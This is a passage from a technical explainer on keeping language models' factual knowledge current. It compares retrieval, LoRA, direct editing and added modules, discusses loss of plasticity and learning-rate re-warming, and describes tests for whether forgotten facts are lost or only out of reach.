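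Retrieval was by far the most accurate. It answered the original questions almost perfectly, as expected, since the store contained those exact questions. Accuracy on reworded questions is a fairer measure. It was 78.6%, or 66.2% when the questions were written in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the time to answer. The whole collection contains only 6.9 million tokens, so it takes little storage.

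But retrieval has a form of forgetting too. As the store grew, accuracy on reworded questions about earlier batches fell because the search found more irrelevant matches. Retrieval also barely helped with questions that combine two facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. That question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar wording easily misses the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The search found both facts for only about 10% of these questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

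### Which method to use

For facts that change often, retrieval is usually the best choice. A developer can correct Messi's club by replacing one record, without retraining the model or risking its knowledge of his birthplace. The store needs dated records and regular cleaning so that it doesn't give the model two different clubs. Retrieval is less suitable when answers depend on several linked facts, when it would make answers too slow, or when the update is meant to improve a skill. Lin and colleagues point out that it is unclear how retrieval would help a model learn from its programming mistakes.

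LoRA is a reasonable choice when thousands of facts have to go into the weights and the model must stay as fast as before. The developer should test several learning rates and ranks, mix in old material and blend the weights after each update. If the addition is kept separate from the original weights, the developer can remove it and get the old model back exactly. Full fine-tuning is also worth testing when there is a lot of new text, especially if LoRA doesn't learn the new material well enough.

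Direct editing suits a few urgent corrections to a model on which someone has already tested the method. The number of edits grows quickly. If each of 500 monthly transfers needs three edits, for the player, the club's squad and the league, the model would receive 1,500 edits a month and pass 5,000 in the fourth month. Restarting from the original weights each time would avoid the accumulated drift, but the developer would have to reapply every correction that still mattered.

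Added modules are easiest to justify when updates are rare, because each update makes the model larger. Sparse memory fine-tuning had the best balance of learning and forgetting in its own tests, and it is worth trying on a model that already has memory layers. For other models, replacing layers and repairing the damage is hard to justify until someone shows that the method works on larger models and on facts that have changed.

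## Restoring a model's ability to learn

An update can also fail because the model keeps the old facts but doesn't learn the new ones. For example, after training on a month of football transfers, a model may still give Rosario as Messi's birthplace but get few of the players' new clubs right. Often the developer has protected the old weights too strictly, and loosening the penalty on changing them fixes the problem. A more serious possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline over long training in the network's ability to learn anything new, which loosening the penalty doesn't fix.

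### Telling lost plasticity from strict settings

To test for loss of plasticity, a developer can train copies of the original model and several later versions, say those after the 10th, 25th and 50th updates, on material none of them has trained on, such as 500 invented facts. Every copy gets the same facts, the same number of training steps and no penalty. The developer records how much each copy's score rises, then deletes the copies. If all of them learn the facts easily, the real update was too restricted. If all of them learn equally little, the learning rate or the training text is probably at fault.

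If the gain shrinks from one version to the next, the model may be losing plasticity. But a learning rate that suits the original model can be wrong for a later version, so the developer should repeat the test at several rates and compare the versions using the best rate for each.

Methods that write facts into a small part of the network need another check, because that part may be full, as it may have been in the *In-Cell Learning* experiment. The check is to add a new part of the same size and train it on the facts. If it learns them well, the rest of the network has not lost its plasticity.

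### Inactive units in image networks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then trained it on thousands of other pairs, one after another. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, at every step size they tried.

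In a second experiment, a network learned picture classes five at a time until there were 100, while it kept training on the old classes. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same pictures. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

To find out what had changed inside the networks, Dohare and colleagues used a cheaper test with 800 tasks of recognising handwritten digits. Three things happened as learning got worse:

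- Up to a quarter of the units stopped responding. These units output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative. If that happens for every picture, the gradient is zero too, and training no longer changes the weights that feed the unit.
- The weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient training.
- The units' outputs became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on.

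Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, made matters worse. About 60% of the units became inactive.

### Resetting little-used units

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

The program occasionally resets the unit with the lowest utility. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers before it has learned something. The program also protects new units from being reset for a while, since their utility starts at zero. In the experiment with 100 classes, the program reset about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

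This removed the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments. On the 5,000th pair of pictures, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a network restarted from random weights took about 125.

But Dohare and colleagues point out that the method does nothing to prevent forgetting, because it measures utility only on current data. Suppose a unit matters only for questions about birthplaces, and the developer trains on 500 batches of transfer news that never activate it. Its utility falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its earlier value, which is less than 1%. The unit then looks useless, and resetting it would delete whatever it contributed to the answer "Rosario". A developer could reduce the risk by including old text in the batches used to calculate utility.

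### Does a larger language model avoid the problem?

Those networks were small image classifiers. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models of eight sizes. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. Each cycle used 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

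After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and threw it away. Vietnamese never entered the main training, so it was new every time. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is small if the loss falls early and far, and compared it with the first cycle:

change (%) = 100 × (area after this cycle / area after the first cycle − 1)

For the larger models, the area shrank at first because training on other languages helped with Vietnamese. It fell by more than 1.5% for the 314-million-parameter model. The area eventually began to grow for every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the lowest point of each smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss. The table converts these onsets into tokens and adds the values from the curve they fitted. The model sizes exclude the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent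 each token.

| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (billion tokens) | Fitted onset (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 22 |
| 12 | 30 | 47 |
| 27 | 80 | 93 |
| 39 | 90 | 124 |
| 53 | 270 | 160 |
| 83 | 270 | 230 |
| 106 | 310 | 282 |
| 314 | 590 | 692 |

The fitted curve is

onset in 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × parameters^0.8269

According to this formula, a model ten times as large can train for only 6.7 times as long before its learning starts to worsen. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the problem without preventing it. The delay is well supported, but the diminishing return is less certain because the exponent comes from eight points and has a standard error of 0.10. An exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to size, is within the usual margin of error.

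The onset also comes well before a model learns badly, because it is the point at which the model learns Vietnamese best. The 27-million-parameter model passed its onset at 80 billion tokens, but it learned Vietnamese worse than after the first cycle only at 320 billion. The effects were small enough that the choice of preceding language often hid them.

The three smallest models in the table, with up to 27 million parameters, also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages was not the cause. The largest of the three did not fall below its starting point until 475 billion tokens. The warning signs from the picture networks were unreliable here. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model learned worse and worse without any such build-up after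 the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for many cycles while learning deteriorated. Developers should therefore test learning directly and not rely on counts of inactive units.

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with the results of Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But they attribute the drop to weights that had become more sensitive to any change, so part of it may be damage to old abilities rather than a failure to learn.

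If the problem depends on the number of tokens, factual updates add little to it. Ten years of monthly Wikipedia differences, at 350 million tokens each, come to 42 billion tokens, just over 2% of 1.8 trillion. A developer who finds that a model learns poorly after a few updates should therefore suspect the settings first. But a model already pretrained far beyond the point where the problem begins may have it before the first update.

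### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for the cause in the feed-forward layers. Like the editing methods, they treat the second weight matrix of such a layer as a memory. Each row is a memory vector, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of the rows:

output = *c*₁ × vector 1 + *c*₂ × vector 2 + …

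The first matrix computes the coefficients *c* from the current text. To get the knowledge entropy, Kim and colleagues ran 2,000 pretraining passages through the model, averaged the absolute size of each coefficient over all tokens, and divided by the layer's total so that the shares add up to 1. Then they calculated

entropy of a layer = −sum of share × log(share)

and added up the layers. With four vectors used equally, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If one vector has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.94. A lower value means that the model leans on fewer vectors.

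Knowledge entropy fell steadily across the published pretraining checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The fall was small, less than 1% for the smaller model, but it could still matter because the gradient for a memory vector is proportional to its coefficient. The most-used vectors therefore also receive the largest updates. Training then keeps storing new facts in the same vectors, where they overwrite old facts and each other.

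To test this, Kim and colleagues took versions of the model from different stages of pretraining and trained each on 210 million tokens, mostly medical abstracts, with 130 paragraphs of invented facts mixed in. Later versions learned less and forgot more. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both.

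The results at other learning rates are more informative. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage improvement in the log-probability of the invented facts, and the second is the percentage fall in the average score on six tests of general ability.

| Learning rate | Early version (16% of pretraining) | Middle version (50%) | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3 / 16.7 | 15.7 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 23.5 |
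| 0.0004 | 25.2 / 10.5 | 24.8 / 12.9 | 18.8 / 19.5 |
| 0.0001 | 21.6 / 2.4 | 23.0 / 3.2 | 22.6 / 7.3 |

At a learning rate of 0.0004, the final version seems to have lost a quarter of its ability to learn. At 0.0001, it learned about as much as the other versions, and more than it had at the higher rate. Most of the apparent loss of plasticity therefore came from a learning rate that was too high for the final version. The final version was still fragile, however, and forgot three times as much as the early version.

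Kim and colleagues also intervened directly. In the final version, they found the half of the memory vectors with the smallest average coefficients and scaled up the first-matrix weights that produce those coefficients:

multiplier = (layer's mean coefficient / this vector's coefficient) × *q*

With *q* = 1, a vector with a coefficient of 0.05 in a layer whose mean is 0.2 gets a multiplier of 4. Values of *q* of 1 or more generally made the model learn more of the invented facts and forget less. Setting *q* to 0.5, which made the less active vectors even less active, had the opposite effect. This supports the idea that concentrated updates do harm. But the treated model never caught up with the middle version, and the same treatment made early and middle versions worse. The experiment also seems to have used the learning rate of 0.0004, and lowering it might have helped as much.

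Kim and colleagues suggest starting updates from a version of the model saved halfway through pretraining. Few developers have one, and its advantage almost disappears at the lower rate.

### Raising the learning rate again

Developers also often set the learning rate too low when updating a model. They usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, often to a tenth of its peak. If they continue at that final rate, the model may barely learn from the new text, and if they lower it again at every update, it soon becomes too low for the model to learn anything. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed re-warming, or raising the rate again before further training.

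Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 405 million parameters. They pretrained it on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003, and then continued with newer English text or with German. In some runs they kept the learning rate at its low final value. In others they raised it to half, the same as or double the old peak, then lowered it to a tenth of that value.

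Models learned the new text best when the learning rate was raised and then lowered. A higher peak improved learning but increased forgetting, while a constant low rate caused the least forgetting. How gradually the rate rose made no lasting difference. The next table shows the results of returning the rate to its old peak. Before the update, the loss on the old text was 2.17.

| New text | Share of old text mixed in | Loss on old text | Loss on new text |
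|---|---|---|---|
| Newer English | 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| Newer English | 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| German | 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| German | 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |

Training on German without replay raised perplexity on the old text from 8.8 to 35. Part of this rise comes from the German text itself, not the higher learning rate. The average score on a set of English tests, including two of factual knowledge, fell from 34.0% to 29.2%, and replay brought it back to 32.5%. The average did not fall after training on the newer English text. The forgetting from re-warming is therefore acceptable if the developer still has old text to mix in, or if the new text resembles the old.

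Raising the learning rate all the way back to its old peak isn't always best. In Li and colleagues' monthly web updates, lowering the peak each month improved scores on both unchanged and changed Wikipedia facts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that re-warming can itself cause forgetting, and proposed schedules that hold the rate constant and fairly high across updates, lowering it only to produce a finished model. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) cites later experiments in which such schedules consistently beat ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate.

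*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes networks that caught up with freshly trained ones only when the learning rate in the second round of training rose well above its peak in the first. This may be because the weights had grown. In a layer that rescales its outputs, doubling all the weights doesn't change the result, so a step of a given length has less effect when the weights are large. A higher learning rate makes up for this, but the larger steps also apply to the weights that store old facts.

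### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

A more drastic remedy acts on the weights themselves. Shrink and perturb makes every weight smaller and adds a little randomness. One common version, applied once before the new training, moves the weights part of the way back to where they were before any training:

new weight = (1 − *s*) × trained weight + *s* × random starting weight

Setting *s* = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting *s* = 1 means starting training from scratch. In the model with two weights, suppose the random start was (0.1, 0.1) and training has reached (1, −2), where both facts are right. With *s* = 0.2, the weights become (0.82, −1.58). Fact A's output drops from 1 to 0.82. Fact B's output, which is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second, moves from −1 to −0.77. This damage occurs before any new training and affects both unchanged and updated facts.

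Dohare and colleagues used a version that shrinks the weights and adds noise at every step. With the right amount of noise, it almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on handwritten digits. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity worse, and too little had no effect.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, tested a one-time reset on a language model with about 100 million parameters. They pretrained it on Wikipedia articles, reset the weights partly or fully, and continued training on a mixture of web text and the same articles. Shrinking and perturbing the weights gave a lower final loss than no reset. A full reset did worse than no reset, so the loss of what the model had already learned outweighed the gain in plasticity.

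FIRE, the paper's own method, did best. A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input and squeezes others, and long training tends to make this more uneven. FIRE replaces each matrix with the closest one that stretches all directions equally, so stretching factors of 4 and 0.1 both become 1, and then rescales the result. Its advantage over shrinking and perturbing is that it has no strength setting to tune. But the old articles stayed in the training mixture throughout, so the model could relearn what the reset had erased. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many facts a model would lose under either method if its developer had only new text.

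Developers who pretrain their own models can try to preserve the ability to learn by using stronger weight decay during pretraining. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by the learning rate times a decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual setting of 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.01% per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different settings and then fine-tuned them. After short pretraining, a setting of 1.0 gave the best fine-tuned scores. After pretraining seven times as long, 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned scores, although the usual 0.1 gave a better pretrained model. They tested mainly reasoning and language tasks, so it is only a plausible guess that the benefit extends to learning facts.

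### What to try when changed facts stay low

The cheap and harmless steps should come first:

1. Check whether the model can complete the training sentences. If it can, the training has worked on the wording but not on the fact, and more varied text will help more than a higher learning rate.
2. Train a copy without penalties, replay or frozen weights. If the copy learns the facts, bring the protections back one at a time to find the one that is too strict. Outdated answers in the replay text are a likely culprit.
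3. Try learning rates both above and below the current one. The final OLMo version learned more at a quarter of the original rate.
4. Run the fixed-budget test on the original model and the current one. If the original learns clearly more, go back to it and teach it all the facts that are still current in a single update. Fifty updates of 300,000 tokens each add up to only 15 million tokens.
5. If the original model learns just as poorly, raise the learning rate towards its old peak and lower it again during training, with old text in the mixture.
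6. Shrink and perturb the weights, or reset units, only on a copy and only with plenty of old text to repair the damage. For a few hundred transfers, it is almost certainly better to leave the weights alone and supply the new clubs by retrieval.

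## Testing whether an old fact is lost or only out of reach

A model that named Rosario as Messi's birthplace before an update may name Paris afterwards. Either training has destroyed the fact, or the weights still hold it but the question no longer retrieves it. A score on unchanged facts counts both as forgetting. Psychologists have distinguished stored memories from accessible ones since at least the 1960s, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

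A developer can look for a missing fact in five ways, ranging from rewording the question to brief retraining. Each test also needs to be run on the model from before the update, because some facts were already out of reach then.

### Rephrasing the question

The easiest test is to rephrase the question. If the model still answers "Rosario" to "Which city is Messi from?", the fact has survived. But rewording alone may not reveal much in a large model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to the article's wording and natural rephrasings.

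The direction of the question mattered more. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% of those that reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. When allowed to reason first, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had missed when answering directly.

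*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that failed old tasks because the original instructions no longer triggered abilities they still had. Adding irrelevant words to the prompt, or supplying a correct line of reasoning, restored performance. Irrelevant words are the better test of whether a model still holds a fact, because a line of reasoning can reveal the answer.

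A right answer is good evidence that the fact survives, provided the model does better than guessing, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is lost, because the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

### Restoring the old context

An update can also change the kind of answer a prompt draws from the model. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt, towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Old abilities return when the prompt looks less like that data, as O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* In simplified form:

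probability of the right answer = probability of inferring the right task × probability of the right answer within that task

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of treating a question about Messi's origins as a question about his birthplace, and when it does, it correctly answers Rosario 90% of the time. Its overall chance of answering Rosario is about 86%. After training on hundreds of football transfers, the model treats the question as one about birthplace only 30% of the time and otherwise names a club or its city. The chance of answering Rosario drops to 27%, although the model's knowledge of birthplaces has not changed.

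The test is therefore to ask for the fact within the kind of text from which the model first learned it. Calderon and colleagues gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, and as known if the model correctly answered four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not recall 26–34% of all the facts directly, or 11–12% even with reasoning. The study used released models rather than ones fresh from a factual update, so a developer checking the effect of an update also needs the earlier model for comparison.

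The surrounding text can also make the answer too easy to guess. A passage about Messi's childhood at Newell's Old Boys, a club in Rosario, would let a model guess the city. Calderon and colleagues limited such guessing by choosing answers that were hard to infer and switching off reasoning during the storage test.

### Measuring the probability of the right answer

A model that answers "Paris" may still give Rosario an unusually high probability. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues' model typically kept 69% of the gain in a statement's probability after failing every question about it. A more informative test is whether Rosario still ranks above wrong answers of the same kind, such as Buenos Aires and Córdoba.

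Palit and colleagues extended this comparison by training a small model on two groups of invented people, whose answers came from separate lists with no cities in common. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Accuracy on the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, without any replay, and then slowly declined. The result of a single test would therefore have depended on when the developer ran it.

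The collapse occurred because training had also raised the scores of the new answers across all the old questions. To remove this shared effect, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in each answer's score over all old questions of the same type and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow erosion remained.

Suppose a model scores Rosario 8 and Paris 5 as Messi's birthplace before an update, and 7 and 9 afterwards. If the update lowered Rosario's score by 1 and raised Paris's by 4 on average across all players, subtracting those changes gives 8 and 5 again, so the model's knowledge about Messi in particular is intact. If the average scores hardly changed, the damage is specific to Messi, and subtracting the average changes won't put Rosario back ahead of Paris.

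In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, whether the old facts recovered depended on the kind of new facts. When the new facts were random details about invented people, accuracy on old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts were the makers of real products, accuracy on old facts kept falling, apparently because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared change stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for repair. Transfers probably resemble the products, since a player's nationality and league help predict his club, so a developer can't count on the old facts returning by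 themselves.

### Reading the answer from internal activations

A developer with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for the answer there before it reaches the output. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that scoring answers from these activations revealed more knowledge in three language models than any method based on their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

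Kim and colleagues scored forgetting in text classification using the model's own output layer, a new classifier trained on the model's frozen activations, and a measure of how well the activations separated the categories without any classifier. They tested four BERT-type models and six small Pythia and Qwen models.

For the Pythia and Qwen models with plain sequential training, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 86.7 points at the output layer. With a newly trained classifier, there was usually almost no forgetting. The measure without a classifier gave a result in between, which suggests that the activations had changed but kept much of the old information. Neither extreme result is enough alone, because the output layer can be biased towards recent categories and a new classifier can compensate for weakened activations, hiding real damage.

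Kim and colleagues then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer. After plain sequential training, this raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for models trained on all tasks together. For three methods that used replay or distillation, accuracy rose from about 41% to 94–96%. The results for plain training differed sharply between two sets of sentences in which the model had to identify relations. Retraining the output layer closed nearly the whole gap with joint training on one set, but left a gap of about 44 points on the other.

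These figures are an upper estimate of what a developer could recover, because the researchers could retrain the output layer for each task before testing. A more practical version, which stored roughly one example per category, raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points on Llama-3.2-1B. Categories are also easier to recover than facts, since many examples share one category but few people share Messi's birthplace. To test for facts, a developer should train the classifier on some people and test it on others. The developer should also try it on a model that never learned those facts, to see how much the classifier can guess.

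### Retraining briefly on other old facts

The most direct test is to retrain a copy of the updated model on a few old questions and check whether it also recovers the answers to other old questions. If training on other players' birthplaces makes the model answer "Rosario" again, it must still have held that fact.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues used this test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

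To test for recovery, they trained copies on half of the old questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken during those 150 steps, and still 96% for copies taken at the end of training. The recovery score required the whole answer to be right, while the score that had dropped counted only the first token, so the comparison probably understates the recovery. The old and new questions had the same format, so restoring the old prompt format would not have shown that these facts survived.

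Retraining on half of the old questions takes far more than a few examples. The often-quoted recovery from ten examples comes from a different test, which measured whether a chat model refused harmful requests. Refusing is one general behavior rather than thousands of separate facts. A developer should try several amounts of retraining and check each time that the model still gets the changed facts right.

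Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of what they call task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. The first training steps mostly undid the earlier question training, and later steps changed the lower layers in a quite different direction. Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early left 44% accuracy on people in the old data, compared with 11% without freezing, while accuracy on people in the new data stayed above 99%. Replaying 20% of the old data did much better, at 77%. Freezing can also block learning. In a series of factual edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing three layers from the start lowered it to 54%.

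The facts used for retraining must not give away the facts in the test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, checked this by retraining a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. The model got at most 31% of the held-out multiple-choice questions right. Deeb and Roger also point out that a failed recovery doesn't prove a fact is gone, since each fact may be hidden in a different place in the model.

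Recovery also becomes harder with time. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately when they put it back into the training text before this deterioration, and much less readily when they put it back afterwards.

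In experiments on an artificial grammar, the time until a behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/learning rate, and the time until its representation decayed was proportional to 1/learning rate². Halving the rate therefore doubles the first and quadruples the second. A model trained for twice as many steps at half the rate would have used up half as large a fraction of the time before the representation decays, during which the behaviour can still be recovered. The fine-tuning text omitted old material but added no new facts, so the timing may differ for a factual update.

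### Old answers that survive an edit

When a fact has been updated, an old answer that remains hidden in the model can be useful, but it can also be a risk. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined models that had been edited with ROME and MEMIT to give false answers. They searched for a single set of weights in the edited layer that could be set to zero to restore the original answers across thousands of different edits.

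Zeroing 10% of the edited layer's weights in GPT-2 XL made the model prefer the original answer in 82% of ROME edits not used in the search, up from 0.2%. Across three models and both editing methods, the figure after zeroing was 68–82%. Blocking the same weights during editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that an edit sends a strong signal that dominates attention in later layers and suppresses the old fact without erasing it. This is plausible, since both methods leave most of the network unchanged.

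*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports similar results without any change to the weights. Specially trained prompts recovered about 80% of the original facts across three models and five editing methods. A developer who has replaced "Barcelona" with "Paris Saint-Germain" should therefore also test whether "Barcelona" can be recovered. The model is right to give that answer for questions about 2019, but if the tests recover it for questions about the present, later training could make the outdated answer reappear.

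### How the diagnosis changes an average score

If a model answers that Messi was born in Paris, a faint trace of "Rosario" in its weights doesn't help the user. The ordinary score measures the answers users receive, so a recovery score should supplement it but never replace it.

A lost fact and one that is only out of reach need different repairs. If the fact is out of reach, the developer may be able to recover it, along with many others they never listed, by briefly training the model on other old questions, retraining its output layer or giving it time to reason. If the fact is lost, the developer has to put it back into the training text, supply it by retrieval or return to an earlier version of the model.

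The following invented results show how much this can matter. A developer tests two updated models on questions about 1,000 unchanged facts, all of which the original model answered correctly, and 500 changed facts. The developer then retrains a copy of each model on 200 other old questions.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts after the update | 55% | 70% |
| Changed facts after the update | 80% | 80% |
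| Average score after the update | 67.5% | 75% |
| Unchanged facts after brief retraining | 93% | 73% |
| Changed facts after brief retraining | 79% | 79% |
| Average score after brief retraining | 86% | 76% |

Model B is clearly better on the first average, and a developer who had to release one of the models unrepaired should choose it. But model A regained 38 of the 45 points it had lost on unchanged facts, while model B regained only 3 of its 30. If a model that never learned these facts scores near zero after the same retraining, guessing can't explain model A's recovery.

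The developer should release the retrained copy of model A. Model B still misses 270 unchanged facts, and more brief retraining is unlikely to help. A better option is to redo model B's update from the original model, with a lower learning rate and more old facts in the replay text.
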